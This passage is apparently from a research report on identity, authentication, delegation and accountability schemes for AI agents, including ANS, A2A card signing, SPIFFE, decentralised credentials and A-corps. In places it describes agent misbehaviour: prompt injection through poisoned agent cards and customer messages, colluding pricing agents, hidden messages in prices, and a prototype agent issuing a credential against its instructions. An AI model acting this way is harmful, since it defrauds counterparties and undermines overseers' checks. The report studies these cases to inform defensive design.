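Alder has registered its purchasing agent in the same way, and the agent now has to find Cedar's. The original proposal, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), included a universal directory, but version 2 leaves searching to independent services that read the log and build their own indexes. Once Alder's agent has Cedar's domain, it requests the domain's DNS records, which give the protocol Cedar's agent uses and the location of its description. If Cedar signs its DNS records, Alder's agent can also check that nobody altered them in transit.

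Starting with the wrong domain can undermine every later check. Courtney and colleagues describe a payment agent told to wire $50,000 to a supplier. An attacker registers a domain that looks like the supplier's and obtains a valid certificate for it. The checks succeed because the attacker does control that domain. Some certificates also confirm an organisation's legal name, but operators rarely use them for agents. Alder's agent therefore needs to get Cedar's domain from a source it already trusts, such as a contract or a business register.

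The agent next opens a connection using mutual TLS, a version of the ordinary web security protocol in which both sides present certificates. Alder's agent sends a greeting that contains a fresh random number. Cedar's server replies with its own random number, its server certificate, a request for Alder's certificate, and a signature over a hash of the exchange so far. Alder's agent verifies the signature, which shows that the other side has access to the matching private key and isn't replaying an old answer. It then sends its own identity certificate and a signature, which Cedar's server checks in the same way.

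An impostor could also produce a matching key and certificate, so each side has to check who issued the certificate. Each side follows the issuer's signature back to a root certificate that it stored in advance. Alder's software comes with the roots of the public authorities, as a browser does. Cedar needs the root of the private authority behind Alder's identity certificate, which someone must have installed. This check proves that a recognised authority issued the certificate and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't prove that the authority did its job carefully.

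Both sides also check the certificate's dates against their own clocks to confirm that the issuer's statement still applies, and they may ask whether the issuer has revoked it. Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen key, and each renewal makes the operator prove control of the domain again. Expiry can also cut off honest agents. If Cedar misses a renewal because its hosting fails, its agent can no longer authenticate, and the registration authority can't renew the certificate for Cedar because only Cedar has the keys.

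The two sides then derive a shared secret from the exchange and use it to encrypt the rest of the session. Each can then be confident that later messages come from whoever completed the handshake. Cedar knows the domain and version of Alder's agent, but Alder knows only that it has reached Cedar's domain. To learn the registered version, Alder's agent looks up Cedar's log entry and checks that it contains the fingerprint of the server certificate just received. During an update, two versions can share the same server certificate, so the look-up may not show which one is answering.

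Clients can choose how many of these checks to run. Courtney and colleagues call the certificate check alone Bronze. Silver adds a comparison with a certificate fingerprint in Cedar's signed DNS records, which would expose a false certificate from a careless public certificate authority, and Gold adds the log. The labels describe what the client verified, not the agent's quality. If a client can't reach the log, it falls back to Silver and records the downgrade. An attacker who could block access to the log could therefore weaken the check, so for a $50,000 payment it would be safer for the client to refuse than to fall back. Cedar can avoid this by attaching a proof from the log to its agent's description, so that clients can check the proof offline.

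The version number is still only a declaration. Courtney and colleagues worry about a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly replaces its model. Their rules require a new registration after every change to the software, but they rely on the operator to report the change. A monitoring service can detect when the agent's published description no longer matches the hash in the log, but not when the model changes and the description stays the same. The draft leaves checks on the running software to future work.

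### Signed agent cards in A2A

In every design, the checker verifies a signature. The designs differ mainly in how the checker learns which public key belongs to whom, and therefore in what it has to trust. With ANS, the checker has to trust the domain name system, the certificate authorities, the registration authority and, for Gold, the log operator.

Agent2Agent (A2A), a prominent protocol for messages between agents, leaves most identity decisions to other systems, but it defines an agent card. This is a file at a fixed location on the agent's domain that lists the agent's addresses, login requirements and skills. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, explains how operators can sign these cards. The operator's software first rewrites the card in a standard form with fixed field order and spacing, because a single extra space would change the hash used for the signature.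 It then signs the result and attaches the signature, the key's name and the key's download address. A client puts the card into the same standard form, downloads the key and verifies the signature.

A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the key's owner signed it. But an impostor can write a false card, sign it with its own key and supply its own download address, and the signature will still verify. Ghumare warns that signing "does not fix identity", so the client must separately decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. Alder's agent might accept only keys from the domain it associates with Cedar, but this again depends on having the right domain.

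Ghumare describes two attacks on agent cards that the security company Palo Alto Networks identified. In shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address that requests are sent to. The client can detect this by checking the signature, if it knows which key to expect. In context poisoning, the card's descriptions or example prompts contain instructions aimed at the client's model. Checking the signature doesn't help if they were already in the card when its operator signed it, so clients need to treat even a verified card as untrusted text.

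Signing cards and checking their signatures are also optional, according to AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation for a software framework that supports A2A. Signatures do little to protect a client that also accepts unsigned cards, because an attacker who can replace a signed card can substitute an unsigned one.

### Identities that a company issues to its own agents

Many agents run as short-lived processes in a company's own systems, where registering each one publicly would be slow and unnecessary. SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a specification for identifying running software, which it calls workloads. When Alder's purchasing agent starts, an identity service that Alder controls might check which machine the process runs on and which cloud account it belongs to. If these match Alder's records, the service issues a credential that soon expires. The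 credential names a trust domain, such as alder.example, and a path within it, such as agents/purchasing.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed about 80 sources in *AI Identity* and judged SPIFFE and related work the most mature option for authentication and ready for production use. But they point out that it authenticates "the container and not the content". The credential shows that Alder's approved process is running, but not what the model inside that process will do next.

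Cedar can verify the credential only if it has the public keys of Alder's identity service, and it then relies on what Alder says about its own agent. This may be enough for an invoice, because Alder is acknowledging the agent as its own. It is weaker evidence if Cedar suspects Alder of wrongdoing, since Alder could give one agent several identities or let several agents share one.

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts workload identities to platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform runs a separate issuer for every customer and gives each agent an identifier that it never reassigns. A service decides once whether to trust an issuer, based on the issuer's published keys, and then accepts the agents the issuer vouches for. Agents don't need to register separately with every service, but the services depend on the platform to keep its customers' agents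 apart.

### Decentralised identifiers and a two-domain prototype

A decentralised identifier, or DID, is an identifier that its owner creates without asking a registrar. It points to a public document containing the owner's keys. A verifiable credential is a third party's statement about the owner of a DID, such as "this agent may place orders for Alder". The agent stores the credential and presents it when asked. The issuer doesn't have to take part in each check, and the agent can show one credential without revealing the others.

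*AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) tests this design with two simulated organisations, which it calls security domains. Each had two agents, one of which issued credentials to the other. The researchers used the LangChain agent framework in one organisation and AutoGen in the other, and connected the organisations through A2A. They stored the public keys on a test ledger, a shared database operated by the Canadian province of British Columbia.

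A new agent started with a basic credential that only its own organisation could verify. It presented this to the issuing agent, which proved its identity in return and then issued a fuller credential. When agents from the two organisations met, each presented its fuller credential and a signature made with its own key. The other agent looked up the keys on the ledger, verified the signatures and decided whether to trust the issuer.

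Software tools performed the cryptography, but the language models ran the procedure. The models followed plain-language instructions on which step came next and passed each credential between the tools and the other agent. The researchers chose this arrangement because a model can interpret claims written in ordinary language, so organisations would not need to agree on a fixed format.

They tested OpenAI models from the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o families, running the procedure within each organisation 100 times per model and the procedure between organisations 10 times per model. GPT-4.1 succeeded in nearly all the runs between organisations and within the AutoGen organisation. Its completion rate within the LangChain organisation was low, even though the instructions were largely the same. Ten runs per model provide little evidence about reliability between organisations, since even ten successes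 out of ten would not rule out a true failure rate of 25%.

Some runs failed because the models forgot data they had already received, waited for messages that never came, or disagreed about which step they had reached. Sometimes the models misspelled or dropped fields while copying a credential, so its signature no longer verified. The signatures worked as intended in those cases, but honest agents still couldn't authenticate. Other runs failed because the software couldn't retrieve an external file that defined the credential's format.

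One failure was a security breach. During a procedure within one organisation, an agent failed to authenticate, but the two agents agreed that checking only one side was enough, and the issuing agent issued the credential against its instructions. This happened once in at least 800 such runs without anyone trying to cause it, and an attacker could argue for the same shortcut.

The cryptography added very little delay. Looking up the ledger and running the tools together took less than 1% of the total time, and the models' responses took most of the rest. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to move credential handling into ordinary code, leaving the model to start conversations, decide what to disclose and interpret claims.

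Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, propose a stricter separation of keys from the model. A wallet, running as a separate process, holds the keys and returns only signed results, so the private key never enters the text that the model reads. The wallet also refuses every forbidden request with the same message, so that an attacker can't learn its rules by trial and error. The prototype's results are a good reason to use this separation in any of the designs, including ANS.

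Agents that use DIDs still have to trust someone. In the prototype, each agent had to trust both the ledger and the organisation that issued the other agent's credential. Other systems keep the key documents on ordinary web servers or in a central public directory, so the checker must trust whoever runs them. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues leave open who should decide which issuers to trust across organisations, but they suggest that the European Union's legal framework for digital identity, which includes lists of trusted issuers, could serve as a model.

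### Signed web requests

A buyer's agent may visit Alder's ordinary website without using an agent protocol. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes that automated clients sign their normal web requests, an approach known as Web Bot Auth. A later version of the IETF draft defines a request header that points the website to the sender's public keys, which the sender publishes at a fixed location on its own domain. The website downloads the keys and verifies the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with a key from that domain signed the request.

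This check is simpler than mutual TLS because the website doesn't send a challenge. Without a challenge, though, someone who copies a signed request might be able to send it again. IETF slides from November 2025 list such replays as an open question, along with performance and how to tie a signature to a particular session. By then, developers had published implementations in five programming languages.

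The website's operator has to trust the domain name system and then judge whether to trust the sender's domain. If a shopping assistant signs requests for all its customers with one key, Alder learns which service sent the agent but not which customer it is acting for. This protects the customer's privacy and may be enough for browsing a catalogue, but Alder would need to know more before accepting a large order on credit.

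Outside the two-domain prototype, there is little evidence about the overhead of these designs. The figures Courtney and colleagues give, a median of under two minutes to process a registration and under half a second to add a log entry, are targets, not measurements.

### Adopted standards and drafts

Several of the designs for agents are still drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), either just submitted or adopted by a working group. Anyone can submit a draft, and it lapses after six months unless someone renews it. When a working group adopts a draft, its members agree to develop it, but they may still change it heavily.

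| Design | Whom the checker must trust | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ANS v2 | Domain system, certificate and registration authorities, log operator | Individual draft with an expiry date of 15 October 2026 |
| A2A card signatures | Whoever vouches for the signing key | Optional part of the published A2A 1.0 specification |
| SPIFFE | The identity service of the agent's own organisation | Published specification in production use |
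| DIDs and verifiable credentials | The ledger or directory, and the credential's issuer | Published web standards, with experimental use for agents |
| Web Bot Auth | The domain that publishes the keys | IETF working group draft since September 2026 |
| Workload Authorization Grant | The platform that hosts the agent | Individual draft |

In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced that it intended to launch ANS as an open standard. The project now has a working reference implementation, but its website, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, describes the specifications as drafts under active development.

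The IETF's main document on agent identity, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), explains how to apply existing standards to agents without inventing new protocols. It began as an individual draft submitted in March. The workload identity working group (WIMSE) later adopted it, and by 9 September a working group document had replaced the original. The Web Bot Auth working group approved a first official draft on 1 September (IETF, 2026).

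Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload like any other program. IETF minutes from June 2026 record the argument that, because "AI is software", standards bodies should identify what is missing and add only that. Otsuka and colleagues argue instead that agents need identity infrastructure designed from first principles, because operators can run many copies of a model at once, an agent may keep no memory between sessions, and its behaviour can vary even when its inputs don't. The two groups disagree less about authentication, since Otsuka and colleagues also consider workload identity ready for use. Their objections matter more for chains of delegation and for predicting an agent's conduct.

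The supporting standards are also unfinished. According to an IETF agenda, the WIMSE group's specification for workload credentials was in its final review in July. Its authors hoped to finish before the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, according to the group's minutes. The working group for OAuth, the existing standard that lets a user give one service limited access to another, listed seven overlapping drafts on delegation alone in its minutes from June 2026. It asked whether to combine them or whether it was still too early.

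The November meeting didn't settle what an agent's identifier should refer to. Flanagan reports that participants in a joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed how loosely existing standards distinguish a piece of software from one running instance of it. According to API Evangelist, a site that tracks software standards, the March draft required each agent to have exactly one stable identifier. That rule makes records easier to follow, but organisations first have to agree on what counts as one agent. Another session considered how to trace delegation and interactions between agents. It was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF uses to explore a subject before deciding whether to form a working group.

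NIST has not issued a standard for agent identity either. Booth and colleagues took comments on their concept paper from 5 February to 2 April 2026. NIST has since published a summary of the responses and opened an online resource hub, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). NIST now accepts feedback continuously. The programme for Galluzzo's conference session in November describes a planned project to demonstrate how agents can be identified, authenticated and authorised.

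In its August blog post, NIST recommends two existing tools, SPIFFE and OAuth 2.0, as a starting point for companies. It describes consumers' agents as a harder problem because a company has little control over how they identify themselves. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is working on credentials that tie an agent to its user, but NIST describes this work as at an early stage.

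Most companies have not yet adopted even the mature tools. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% use shared keys for them. If several of Alder's agents use the same key, Cedar can't tell them apart, whichever standard it supports.

### Genuine identity and bad conduct

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a customer's message, and Cedar's sales agent reads it and starts sending buyers a different bank account number. The agent's certificate and log entry are genuine, so every check in the handshake succeeds. The wallet that Subramanian and Sengupta propose could stop the attacker from stealing Cedar's key, but the agent could still use the key for the attacker's purposes, within whatever limits the wallet enforced.

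Authentication doesn't catch bad instructions either. If Alder's manager tells the purchasing agent never to run out of grinders, the agent might order 2,000 instead of 200. The order would still pass Cedar's identity check because it came from the right agent. A signed limit on the agent's authority could prevent the purchase.

The pricing agents of Alder and Birch could also exchange valid certificates and then collude in an encrypted session. Courtney and colleagues leave assessing an agent's conduct to outside audits and reputation services. The marketplace couldn't read the agents' messages, though it might learn from connection records that two domains had been in contact. It would then need to know who was responsible for the agents at those domains.

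## Linking an agent to an accountable person or company

Suppose an agent orders 200 coffee grinders from Cedar, the wholesaler, and nobody pays. Cedar's records contain a valid signature, but whoever placed the order may have created the signing key just for that order and deleted it soon afterwards. Cedar can refuse future orders signed with the key, but to recover the money it needs a link from the key to a person or company it can sue, and the link has to outlast the agent. A marketplace investigating collusion needs the same link.

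### Models, deployments and instances

The link has to start from something Cedar can identify. That could be the model, the deployment (one organisation's setup of a model, with its own instructions and tools) or the running instance.

Identifying the model would lead Cedar to its developer, who may have thousands of customers and know nothing about the order. Identifying the deployment would lead to whoever configured the agent, and identifying the instance could lead to the user who started it. Which of these matters most depends on what went wrong. If the model misreads quantities, its developer has to fix it for everyone. If a shop told its agent never to run out of stock, the fault lies in that shop's deployment. If an attacker slipped an instruction into one conversation, only that instance misbehaved, and others from the same deployment may have carried on normally.

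### What an ID would contain

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the founding proposal for identifying instances. It defines an instance as a user plus a history of interaction, which is roughly one chat session. Each instance's ID would contain a unique string, such as a code for the system followed by a code for the instance, and any other information that might help someone dealing with the instance. That information could include reported incidents, test results, the agent's instructions, and the agents that created it or that it has created.

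The proposal assigns most of the work to deployers, the companies that run AI systems for users. To start, each deployer would link its IDs to the system's documentation, to a database of incidents involving that system, and to the IDs of each instance's ancestors and descendants. Chan and colleagues would attach the user's identity only in high-stakes settings, and even then might show it only to government authorities.

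Suppose a shopping agent malfunctions and floods discussion forums with messages. Each forum can already block the access token it gave the agent, but the agent can move on to the next site. If the agent sends the same ID everywhere, the forums can all report that ID to the deployer, who can shut the instance down and tell its user.

Chan and colleagues also imagine a scammer whose agent starts many sub-agents through different deployers to make phone calls. The phone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of its call, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The police might find the user anyway by tracing internet addresses, so Chan and colleagues claim only that IDs would save time. The scammer could avoid being traced through IDs by choosing deployers that don't issue them, unless the phone company refuses to connect agents without IDs.

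Signatures can protect an ID from forgery and from reuse by a different agent, but as with agent cards, they can't guarantee that its contents are accurate. For example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the document that described the model's tests. A user can also lend an ID, or buy something for someone the seller would have refused, much as some adults buy alcohol for minors.

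Given these limits, Chan and colleagues recommended only modest experiments, mainly where agents move large sums or contact people. They thought services should still admit agents without IDs, perhaps with a cap on their number of requests.

*Provable Authority* (2026) describes several payment systems for agents that have since appeared. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a customer's approval as a signed mandate that contains a hash of the transaction, so nobody can reuse the approval for a different purchase. A protocol from OpenAI and Stripe standardises checkout, and one from Visa authenticates agents to merchants. These systems are narrower than the IDs that Chan and colleagues proposed, because they focus on the current purchase rather than the agent's past incidents or ancestors. General identity schemes such as Agent Name Service and Web Bot Auth don't replace those IDs either,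 because they can't identify a particular instance of an agent.

### Copies, versions and sub-agents

A scheme that identifies instances needs rules for what counts as a new one. Chan and colleagues suggest that a saved conversation should keep its ID when the user reopens it. If the user regenerates an answer and then continues from both versions, each branch gets its own ID with a link to the original. If someone fine-tunes a model by training it further on their own data, the result gets a new system code because its behaviour may have changed.

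Deployers can apply these rules only to changes they can see. A user who pastes an old conversation into a new session breaks the link between the old conversation and the new one. A user can also create a third agent by combining the output of two companies' agents on a home computer, and neither company would know.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. A homeowner lets Claude speed up a slow internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, which consult a service built on GPT-7 and send small Qwen agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. By then the Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the Claude agent that approved one of the connections. It isn't clear whether the story contains one agent,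 18 or several dozen.

Arbel and colleagues divide the problem into thin identity, which ties every action by an AI to a human principal, and thick identity, which sorts the AIs themselves into lasting units with coherent goals so that the law can penalise the unit that acted. They think thin identity is insufficient because owners can't foresee or supervise everything their agents do. To explain why the boundaries between units matter, they imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a court that always blames Anna. Betty then has no reason to behave. But if the twins care only that at least one of them gets what she wants, the court has to punish both to deter either. Copies of an agent could be like the twins in either case, and nobody can tell which by looking at the software.

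Their solution is a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. Humans would own it and AI agents would run it. It could hold property, sign contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. When an owner formed an A-corp, one agent would receive the company's master key. That agent could issue tokens with narrower powers to its copies and sub-agents, for example letting one inspect network settings and another spend up to $100. The law would treat anything done with a valid token as the A-corp's act. The A-corp couldn't escape responsibility by blaming a rogue sub-agent, because the law wouldn't recognise sub-agents as separate actors. An investigator would trace the token to the master key and then to the owner, without having to decide how many agents took part.

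A national registry would store each A-corp's public keys and could also store the limits on each agent's authority. An entry might allow an agent to commit the A-corp to at most $10,000, in one market and until a certain date. If the agent tried to sign a contract for $12,000, the other party's check would fail. A company's human representatives are harder to check, since the limits on their authority may be in an internal document that outsiders never see.

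No such registry exists. The nearest precedents are laws in Wyoming and Tennessee that recognise organisations governed by an algorithm. An A-corp would provide thin identity fairly directly if the registry checked who the owners are. But its owners would normally have limited liability, so a victim might identify the owner and still recover very little if the company had few assets.

The case for thick identity depends on the prediction that agents will share an A-corp's master key only with agents that have the same goals, because they need the A-corp's money and computing power. A-corps whose agents share the key with the wrong agents would lose their assets and disappear, and the survivors would behave like single agents with consistent aims. Arbel and colleagues support this mostly by analogy with ordinary companies, and current agents may not guard their keys so carefully. For example,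 one agent in Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues' prototype issued a credential after a failed check.

Arbel and colleagues also expect voluntary registration to fail in some of the cases that matter most. A seller may want to know who is behind a buyer's agent in case the buyer doesn't pay, but two parties to an illegal deal both prefer anonymity. Two colluding shops are in the same position, so neither would insist on seeing the other's registration. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require agents to present credentials and businesses to check them.

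### A delegation chain with a $100 limit

A service can know who owns an agent without knowing whether the owner authorised what it did. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a service to check both at once. The proposal builds on OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, in which an identity provider such as Google confirms a user's identity to other websites.

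Suppose the grinder buyer wants to spend no more than $100, including delivery. The chain would work as follows:

1. The buyer signs in to the identity provider, which issues a user token, a signed statement about who the buyer is.
2. The buyer registers the agent with the provider. The agent's own token contains its identifier and, optionally, a description of its capabilities and limitations.
3. The buyer signs a delegation token, which contains the agent's permissions and an expiry date. It also contains hashes of the other two tokens, so nobody can reuse it for a different buyer or agent.
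4. The agent finds a grinder for $82 and starts a sub-agent to arrange delivery. It signs a second grant that gives the sub-agent part of its own authority.
5. The sub-agent presents the whole chain to a courier, which checks each signature, each expiry date and whether anyone has revoked a grant.

| Grant | What it allows | Limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer to agent | One grinder and its delivery | $100 | Friday |
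| Agent to sub-agent | Delivery only | $15 | Monday night |

Each link can reduce the authority but not increase it. The sub-agent may do only what both grants allow, so it can spend up to $15, the lower of the two limits. If the agent had mistakenly written $150 in the second grant, the courier would still apply the buyer's limit of $100. The courier has to see the whole chain to do this, because if it checked only the last grant, it would accept the $150.

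South and colleagues describe a less rigid version of the fourth step for agents from different organisations, whose systems may define permissions differently. The first agent sends its limits in ordinary language, and the second replies with its interpretation in machine-readable form. In their example, a project manager's agent asks an accounting agent for financial data, and the accounting agent proposes read-only access to two columns of one dataset. The user or the first agent approves the proposal, and the system logs the result.

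The approval matters because ordinary language is ambiguous, and an attacker might trick a model into writing a broader permission than the user intended. But people who receive too many approval requests start to accept them without reading. South and colleagues therefore rely mainly on strict, machine-readable limits on what an agent can access. They leave it to future work to test how well models translate ordinary language into these limits.

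Even perfect narrowing at each link doesn't cap total spending. The buyer's agent could start ten delivery sub-agents with $15 each. Every grant would be well under $100, but together they would allow $150 of spending. Copying the agent causes the same problem. Two copies with the same $100 token could each buy an $82 grinder from a different shop, and neither shop would see the other's order.

Someone therefore has to keep a running total. *Provable Authority* proposes a system that reserves the money before it approves a purchase. After the grinder purchase, $18 of the buyer's $100 remains. If two sub-agents each request $15 at the same moment, a system that checks both requests before recording either would approve both, and the total would reach $112. Reserving the first $15 before checking the second request would leave only $3, so the system would refuse the second. Each approval works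 only once, so a sub-agent can't reuse it. The drawback is that every purchase is disclosed to a central service.

The chain is also only as reliable as the identity at the top. South and colleagues would accept anything from an email account to a more rigorous digital identity. If the user token rests on a free email address, every signature can be valid and Cedar could still have nobody to sue. The limits also often depend on the other party to enforce them. A courier that wants the business has some reason to overlook a limit, although a bank or card company handling the payment could refuse it.

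The law already holds companies responsible for some of what their software does. South and colleagues cite the case of Air Canada, which argued that it wasn't liable for incorrect information from its chatbot. The airline lost because the chatbot was part of its website. The doctrine of apparent authority can also bind a principal to an act it never authorised, if the other party reasonably believed that it had. A signed chain would leave less room for such disputes, because a shop that had read the $100 limit could hardly claim that it thought a $500 order was authorised.

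### Registries in China and in finance

China has gone further than most countries towards a general register of agents. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains GB/Z 185-2026, a series of seven standards documents that cover the overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, capability descriptions, discovery, interaction and tool use. An operator applies to a registration provider, which verifies the agent, opens an account for it and issues a code and credentials. The provider can later suspend, reactivate or revoke the registration. Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact.

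Each code belongs to exactly one agent. The ministry's explanation doesn't define when a copy or a new version counts as a second agent, so the difficulty Arbel and colleagues describe remains. It also doesn't specify who may learn the name of an agent's owner. A central register has one clear advantage over scattered keys, because suspending a code could stop an agent at every service that checks the register.

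The documents are not yet binding. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, a report from a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes them as guiding technical documents and says China's standards agency plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory after organisations have tested them. Foreign companies might then need Chinese codes for any agents they run in China. Ma's newspaper report, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, lists 27 organisations in the first group of pilots, including Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom. Its headline gives the number of documents as eight, but the ministry lists seven.

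*China Releases First National Standards for AI Agent Interoperability and Identity*, published on the anonymous website 0dev, puts the number of codes in use at more than 2,000. That figure is unconfirmed, as neither the ministry's explanation nor SESEC's account of the official press conference gives a number.

A suitable identifier already exists for companies. The legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that regulators introduced after the 2008 financial crisis, when they struggled to work out which firms had traded with which. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the system. Accredited issuers check each company against official records, such as a national company register, and publish its legal name and address.

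An ordinary LEI is public, so anyone can copy it into an agent's description. GLEIF's verifiable version, the vLEI, adds signatures. GLEIF authorises issuers, an issuer signs a credential for the company, and the company can then have credentials issued to people who act for it in particular roles. This chain could extend to agents. If an authorised manager at Alder signed a grant for its purchasing agent, Cedar could follow the signatures from the agent to Alder and up to GLEIF. Cedar would then know Alder's legal name, which it couldn't establish just from Alder's control of a web domain.

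The LEI system also asks companies to report the parent company that includes them in its accounts. In a collusion inquiry, this could reveal that Alder and Birch have the same parent, and a marketplace would then no longer treat their matching prices as the behaviour of two independent rivals. But the system doesn't publish the names of individual owners, so two shops that belong to the same person could still look unconnected. An LEI also identifies a company, not its agents, so Alder would need separate identifiers to tell its pricing agent from its purchasing agent. An ordinary consumer who sends an agent shopping doesn't qualify for an LEI.

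### Privacy, exclusion and pseudonyms

A consumer's agent raises harder questions, because making it traceable may make its user traceable too. Chan and colleagues point out that even if an ID has no name attached, the times and details of the agent's activities may be enough to identify its user. A shared ID would also allow the cross-site tracking that Flanagan warned about, and advertisers or political campaigns might use it to influence the user's agent directly. If a deployer keeps a list matching IDs to users, that list becomes a target for hackers and for governments that want to monitor their critics.

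Requiring IDs could also exclude people. If most services demand them, people who run agents on their own computers may have to switch to a large deployer or lose access. Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automated ID issuer modelled on Let's Encrypt, which made website certificates easy to get. They also worry that services could use information attached to agents' IDs to rank users and refuse people who merely resemble past fraudsters.

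One reply to the privacy objection is to hide the owner's identity from shops but let courts obtain it. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a credit card. The merchant learns that the card is valid, while the bank knows who the cardholder is and discloses it only when legal process requires. Similarly, Alder could check an agent's credentials without learning its owner's name.

Pairwise pseudonyms are one way to build this separation, and OpenID Connect already supports them. The identity provider gives the same user a different identifier at each service. A common method is to hash the service's name together with the user's account number and a secret that only the provider knows:

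pseudonym = hash(service, account, secret)

Alder and Birch would each see a stable identifier for the buyer, but the two identifiers wouldn't match, and neither shop could trace its identifier back to the account. The provider could, so if the buyer's agent defrauded Alder, a court could order the provider to reveal whose account produced Alder's identifier. The agent's own identifier would also have to differ from shop to shop, because otherwise the shops could compare it to recognise the same buyer.

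Pseudonyms don't hide anything from the provider. South and colleagues warn that a provider which handles every sign-in can track an agent across services and profile its user. They see verifiable credentials as more private, since no central provider has to take part in each check. But someone must still be able to connect the credential to a person if a court is to trace it, so the sensitive record still exists elsewhere. Alder and Birch may also be able to link the pseudonyms by comparing payment details, the wording of requests or the real address where the grinder has to be delivered.

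Legal process is only as good a safeguard as the courts that apply it. A provider may receive a demand from a foreign country where the police need no judge's approval. A provider based somewhere that ignores all foreign requests would protect fraudsters as well as dissidents. Arbel and colleagues don't fully settle how private their scheme would be. They want the credential to hide the owner from counterparties in ordinary dealings, but they also want owners to disclose themselves when they form an A-corp and changes of ownership to go on public record. If anyone can use an A-corp's number to look up its owner, the credential hides very little.

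Pseudonyms don't prevent exclusion, because a person still needs an account with a provider that services accept. Chan and colleagues would let agents without IDs use services under tighter limits, while Arbel and colleagues would shut unregistered agents out of legitimate finance. A tiered rule could keep small purchases open to everyone, but a colluder could then split a large transaction into small ones, and a shop that sees only unlinked pseudonyms might not notice.

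The same separation can hide collusion. A court usually needs some evidence of wrongdoing before it orders a provider to name anyone, and evidence of collusion may consist of a pattern across several markets. Suppose one company runs seller accounts in five marketplaces under five pseudonyms and uses them to push prices up. Each marketplace's operator sees one unremarkable seller. The identity provider could match the accounts, but it has no reason to look at prices, and requiring it to do so would give it even more information about everyone else.

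## How capabilities are declared and checked

A marketplace operator can know which company runs an agent but know little about what the agent can do. Capability declarations could provide that information, but only if they cover the relevant capabilities and someone can check them.

### What a declaration contains

One of the more detailed formats is AgentFacts, a signed record that describes a single agent. Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DNS*, propose it as part of NANDA, a planned worldwide index of AI agents. They illustrate it with a record for a Salesforce translation agent:

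| Item | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Skills | Translation between more than 25 languages, and summarisation |
| Tools | None listed |
| Permissions | Two that a caller needs to use the agent, but none that the agent itself holds |
| Underlying model | Not given |
| Test results | Performance score of 4.8, availability of 99.93% over 90 days |
| Latest audit | 1 April 2025, by "Capabilities Auditor v2.1" |
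| Certification | Issued by Salesforce on 15 March 2025, valid for one year |

This illustrative record has flaws that would matter in a real one. The agent is described as supporting more than 25 languages, but its list of supported languages contains six. The record gives a score of 4.8 without a scale or the name of a test. Salesforce certifies its own agent, and the certificate is 17 days older than the latest audit, so it can't reflect what the auditor found.

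A useful record of Alder's pricing agent would need most of the missing items. It would list the agent's model, its instructions, the range of prices it may set, and its tools, such as a feed of Birch's prices and a function that changes Alder's own.

### Services, permissions and abilities

In these formats, "capability" can mean a service the agent offers to others, a permission it holds, or an ability, meaning something the agent could do whether or not it offers to do it or has permission.

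*Multi-agent Collaboration Protocol Suites Architecture* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "capability" to mean a service. In this draft standard, each agent registers a description of its functions with a gateway, which matches other agents' requests to those descriptions. *OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Fane, 2026) defines a capability as a permission, written in a form such as "file:read" or "payment:process". A service compares an agent's declared permissions with those an operation requires and rejects the request if one is missing. Google Cloud's *JSON schemas*, a reference page for developers, describes the skills on an A2A agent card as capabilities the agent "possesses". The fields for each skill hold a name, a description, tags and sample requests, so the skills amount to a list of services, though the word "possesses" suggests abilities.

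Alder's agent might offer price quotes and have permission to change Alder's prices. It might also be able to predict from Birch's last 50 price changes that Birch will follow an increase. That ability matters most for tacit collusion, but none of these formats has a field for it. Alder has no commercial reason to add one, since it publishes its declaration to attract business.

Permissions can stand in for abilities when an agent's tools are narrow. An agent whose only tool reads one database can't do much else in the outside world. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) contrasts such tools with unbounded ones, such as a tool that runs any code the agent writes. An accurate declaration that includes code execution can still give the marketplace very little information, because the code might calculate a discount or hide a message to Birch in the last digit of a price.

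### Self-description and outside vouching

An A2A agent card is an agent's description of itself. Ghumare gives a sample card for an agent with one skill, described as "Say hi." The card's "capabilities" block covers only protocol features, such as whether the agent can stream its answers. Clients can test these features easily. For example, if a card doesn't offer push notifications, the agent must return a specific error when a client requests them.

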